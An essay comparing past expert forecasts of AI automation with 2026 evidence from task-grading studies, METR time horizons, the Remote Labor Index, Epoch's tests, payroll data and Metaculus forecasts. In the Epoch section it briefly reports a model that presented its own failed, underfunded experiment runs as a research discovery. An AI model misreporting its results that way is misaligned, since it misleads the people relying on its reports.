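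The race formula works best when narrow and general AI are separate technologies, as tractors and language models are. When improvements to the same model automate more tasks and also bring general AI closer, x and h are no longer independent. The GATE approach fits that case better, but it handles separate technologies less well because it places a robot that lays bricks and a program that checks invoices on a single scale of computing power.

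Specialised machines would also remain useful after general AI arrived. A general AI might design a robot that only picks strawberries, because it would be cheaper to run than one that could do everything. The robot would be narrow, but the work it took over would not count as automation before general AI.

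## How do the projections compare with what has been measured by 2026?

Some of the dates AI researchers gave in the 2016 and 2018 surveys have now passed. Language models could translate ordinary text and write good school essays earlier than the researchers expected, but robots could fold laundry only later than expected. The table lists forecasts that are already due or due soon. For the 2016 survey, each date is the one by which the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task.

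| What machines would do | Survey | Expected by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate most text as well as a fluent but untrained bilingual | 2016 | 2024 | About a year early |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2016 | 2026 | About three years early |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Late |
| Drive trucks better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due |
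| Do 40% of people's paid tasks | 2018 | 2023 | No agreed measure |
| Do 60% of people's paid tasks | 2018 | 2028 | No agreed measure |

The best language models could do both writing tasks by 2023. By early 2026, robots had folded laundry in unfamiliar homes, but matching a shop worker's speed is harder. Self-driving taxis can handle the driving itself in some cities, but the truck forecast covers the driver's whole job, done at a lower cost than a human driver.

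Four milestones are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with AI advancing faster at language tasks than at physical tasks.

### Did machines reach 40% of tasks by 2023?

McKinsey estimated in 2017 that about half of all work activities could technically be automated. A year later, surveyed researchers guessed 21.5%. By McKinsey's estimate, AI had reached the level in the five-year forecast before anyone made it. If experts differ by a factor of two about the present, they are unlikely to agree on whether a five-year forecast came true.

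Direct tests narrow the range a little. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had workers grade AI's attempts at 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. They used a language model to pick out tasks on which language models could save at least 10% of the time, which excluded purely physical work. They then collected 12,078 examples of these tasks and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job scored the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 that it matched an average worker's, and 9 that it was better.

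Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. The 2018 survey asked about doing tasks as well as a typical person, so the share scoring at least 8 is the closest match. But the tested tasks make up only about 35% of O\*NET's list. Language models would manage about 18% of all tasks if they could do none of the untested ones, and 50% if they did equally well on those.

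The 40% forecast falls inside that range. The range leaves out robots and older software, and counting them would raise the share. But it includes models released after 2023, which were better than those available at the deadline.

The forecast of 60% by 2028 may be equally hard to score. If recent progress continues, Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to match an average worker on 85–96% of these tasks by 2030. Even if language models could do 90% of the tasks that suit them, they alone would reach 60% of all tasks only if at least two thirds of all tasks suited them.

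### Fewer failures every year

On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' share of acceptable answers rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. This means it falls by 22% to 27% a year, roughly 13 to 16 times the historical automation rate of 1.7%.

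The two rates measure different things, because a model can give an acceptable answer in a test while firms still pay people to do the task. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that a given success rate does not mean firms could or should automate that share of tasks now. The models in the test received all the information they needed, but in an office that information may be incomplete or spread over several systems. Mertens and colleagues also treat their projection as an upper bound, since progress in computing and algorithms could slow.

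A success rate of 70% could mean that AI always succeeds at seven tasks in ten, or that it succeeds 70% of the time at every task. In the first case a firm could hand over seven tasks completely. In the second it might hand over none, because someone would have to check every answer to find the bad ones.

Suppose the second case is closer to the truth, and firms will hand over a task only when AI fails at most 5% of the time. If the failure rate halves every two and a half years from 30% in late 2025, AI would reach that standard in about 2032. A firm that could tolerate only 1% would wait until about 2038. Firms would automate little for years, and then a great many tasks would meet their standards at around the same time.

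The test results offer some support for this. The share of tasks on which models produced acceptable work varied only moderately between fields, from 50% for text-based legal tasks to 69% for text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. It also fell little as tasks got longer, from about 70% for five-minute tasks to 57% for eight-hour ones on the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted. They describe this as a rising tide, in contrast to a crashing wave that suddenly covers one group of tasks after another. They expect the gradual rise to give workers and governments time to adapt, but adoption could be more sudden than the improvement in AI if firms all wait for AI to reach the same high standard.

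### Longer projects

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

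AI already appears to meet part of Karger and colleagues' slow scenario for 2030, in which it can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. But METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, and models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because software can check the answers, but software can't check whether a new research direction is good.

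The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human graders compare each result with a paid professional's work and count the project as automated if the AI's version is at least as good. The index covers 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took freelancers 11.5 hours.

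When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that American export controls interrupted that test after 218 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would still have been 14.6%.

The share of projects that AI can't complete therefore fell from 97.5% to about 84% in around eight months, or by roughly 20% a year. Failures on O\*NET's text-based tasks are declining at a similar rate, although the two tests have little in common. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up, in which a second AI agent criticised the work and sent it back for correction.

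Testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, three times the limit for other models. Freelancers had earned an average of $600 per project. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 every time, each successful project cost about $930, not including the cost of checking which one in six was good enough. At that cost, few clients would have saved money by giving the AI every project, though prices are likely to fall.

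新智元 also reports that longer projects were no harder for AI than shorter ones. This is closer to the nearly flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found than to METR's results. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to other remote work.

METR's measure may even be a poor guide to AI companies' own research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of the measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The extrapolations convert scores on a different index into time horizons, which may account for some of the gap.

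### Can AI do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI ran a smaller but stricter test of AI on work its own employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round. Staff graded the results against the standard they expect of each other, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

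The best models scored 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. One model ran an experiment with too small a budget, so 22% of its runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models in the new round met the employee standard on any task. The top score rose by 17 points between October and November, but there were still no tasks in the test that Epoch could hand over to AI.

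That zero is slightly misleading. It excludes making a basic chart, a task Epoch had removed because AI could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate this task in their daily work. Automated tasks tend to drop out of O\*NET's ratings in the same way.

### How much work have people handed over?

People use AI for much less than it can do. According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026.

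By a rough calculation, AI would have had to take over an extra 5.8% of human work between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and May 2026 to have doubled the historical automation rate. If only daily users handed over any work, each would have had to hand over nearly two fifths of their job. Some programmers may have done so, but that seems far too high for the typical user, who still has meetings to attend and customers to deal with.

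Surveys of users miss some automation. Forecasters on Metaculus point out that people may not realise how many of their ordinary programs contain AI. Workers also would not report programs that run unattended.

Company accounts capture both kinds of automation in principle. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found flat profit margins among 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Their inflation-adjusted revenue per worker was also flat. Flat margins are weak evidence of slow automation, because competition can force firms to pass their savings on to customers. Flat revenue per worker is harder to reconcile with rapid automation, since a firm that automates a tenth of its work should be able to sell as much with fewer people.

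AI has also created work for some of the people it might have replaced. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that result, but the finding fits the long history of machines taking over some tasks while new ones appear.

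AI companies are the heaviest users of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that a firm can change how it works within a year or two. Most firms will probably take longer, because Anthropic builds the technology, employs people who want to use it and does most of its work on computers.

### Fewer young programmers

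The clearest sign of AI in employment records is among workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examine payroll records for millions of Americans up to September 2025. They find that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 20% since late 2022. The pattern is similar for young customer service workers, while the number of young health aides has grown.

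Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to the least exposed fifth. An earlier, widely discussed version of the study put the fall at 13%. The researchers compared people in the same firm in the same month. If higher interest rates make a firm cut all its hiring by a tenth, for example, the cut affects exposed and unexposed jobs equally, so it doesn't change the comparison.

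Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, such as accounting, but rose in those where people use it as an aid, such as nursing. The trends held when the researchers excluded technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. Pay did not clearly diverge between exposed and unexposed occupations.

Danish records cast doubt on the explanation. Karger and colleagues summarise a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found a similar fall among young Danish workers but no link between the fall and whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young staff directly, firms that use it should have cut more of those jobs than firms that don't.

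The American comparison can't settle this, because it controls for shocks that affect a whole firm but not those that affect one occupation. If companies hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped, the data would look much the same. The Danish result isn't decisive either, because firms may hire less when they expect AI to do the work soon, even if they haven't bought it yet, and Danish employers may respond differently from American ones.

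Broader evidence shows little change. Karger and colleagues cite one study that found a stable mix of occupations in the United States. Another study they cite found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages had not fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves think AI's effect on total employment is "likely small right now".

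Both findings can be true partly because the affected group is small. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of all workers and a fifth of them are in the most exposed occupations. A 16% fall in employment among that fifth would then remove about 0.3% of all jobs over roughly three years. At the historical rate, machines take over about 5% of the remaining human tasks in the same time, usually without reducing total employment.

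### What forecasters expect by 2035

The forecasters on Metaculus expect American employment to rise to 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, then fall to 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Metaculus treats the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection of about 3% growth over a decade as roughly what would happen with little AI. On that assumption, AI is the main reason for the gap of seven percentage points between the two forecasts.

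Forecasters also expect the workweek to shrink by about two hours by 2035. If it starts at 38 hours, people would do about 9% less paid work in total than in 2025. Treating the whole gap between the forecast and the official projection, including the shorter workweek, as extra automation would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to the historical rate. This estimate is probably too low, because many people who lose tasks to machines find other work and so aren't counted in the gap.

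Forecasts for individual occupations differ from what the usual exposure scores suggest. Teachers have high scores, but forecasters expect their numbers to fall only slightly, because parents and schools will want people in classrooms. Warehouse workers have low scores because their work is physical, yet forecasters think robots will have begun to replace more of them by 2035. New graduates may fare worst, with an unemployment rate nearly double its 2025 level.

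Forecasters are very unsure about the later dates. One expects a long tail of awkward tasks to keep people employed even in jobs that seem easy to automate. Another expects mass unemployment by 2035 but thinks a public backlash could slow AI down.

### Has automation left its historical pace?

No measurement so far shows the economy-wide automation rate rising above its historical level of around 2% a year. But Jones and Tonetti's series ends in 2023, and nobody has extended it. The evidence from 2024 to 2026 consists of tests of what AI can do, which show rapid change, and figures on use, revenue and employment, which show little change.

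Past technologies lead us to expect such a gap. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors provided only about 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. Older factories ran all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor saved little, and owners gained much more when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Between 1899 and 1919, the share of power from other sources shrank by 3% to 4% a year.

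Personal computers, the internet and similar technologies spread faster. Arnon's adoption figures imply that the share of workers not using them at work shrank by 5% to 7% a year over the first decade. Using a computer is a much smaller step than handing a task over to it, so these rates are closer to an upper limit for automation by office software than to a forecast.

New technology can take years to replace workers, even when their work is barely needed. One Metaculus forecaster notes that digital cameras had made most photo processing work obsolete, but the number of people doing it still took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015. That is a decline of 13% a year.

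Earlier technologies in McKinsey's study took eight to 28 years to approach full use. If language models take as long, then between 2033 and 2053 firms would reach the point of having handed over most of the tasks that AI could do reliably and cheaply in 2025. Today's employment figures mostly reflect machines that were available before ChatGPT, so they are poor evidence against forecasts of rapid automation.

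Adoption delays of this length matter less for the 2060s than they do now. For work to be automated by 2065, machines would have to be able to do it at a competitive price by somewhere between 2037 and 2057. If Mertens and colleagues are even roughly right about 2030, machines would be technically able to do most text-based tasks years earlier than that. Adoption delays are a stronger reason for caution about physical work, because the technology may not be ready for decades.

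A large acceleration should become visible much sooner. If McKinsey's September projection is right, machines will take over about 29% of 2025's working hours by 2030, compared with 8% at the historical rate. Even a rough measure, such as a language model's scores for a few hundred tasks, ought to detect a difference that large.
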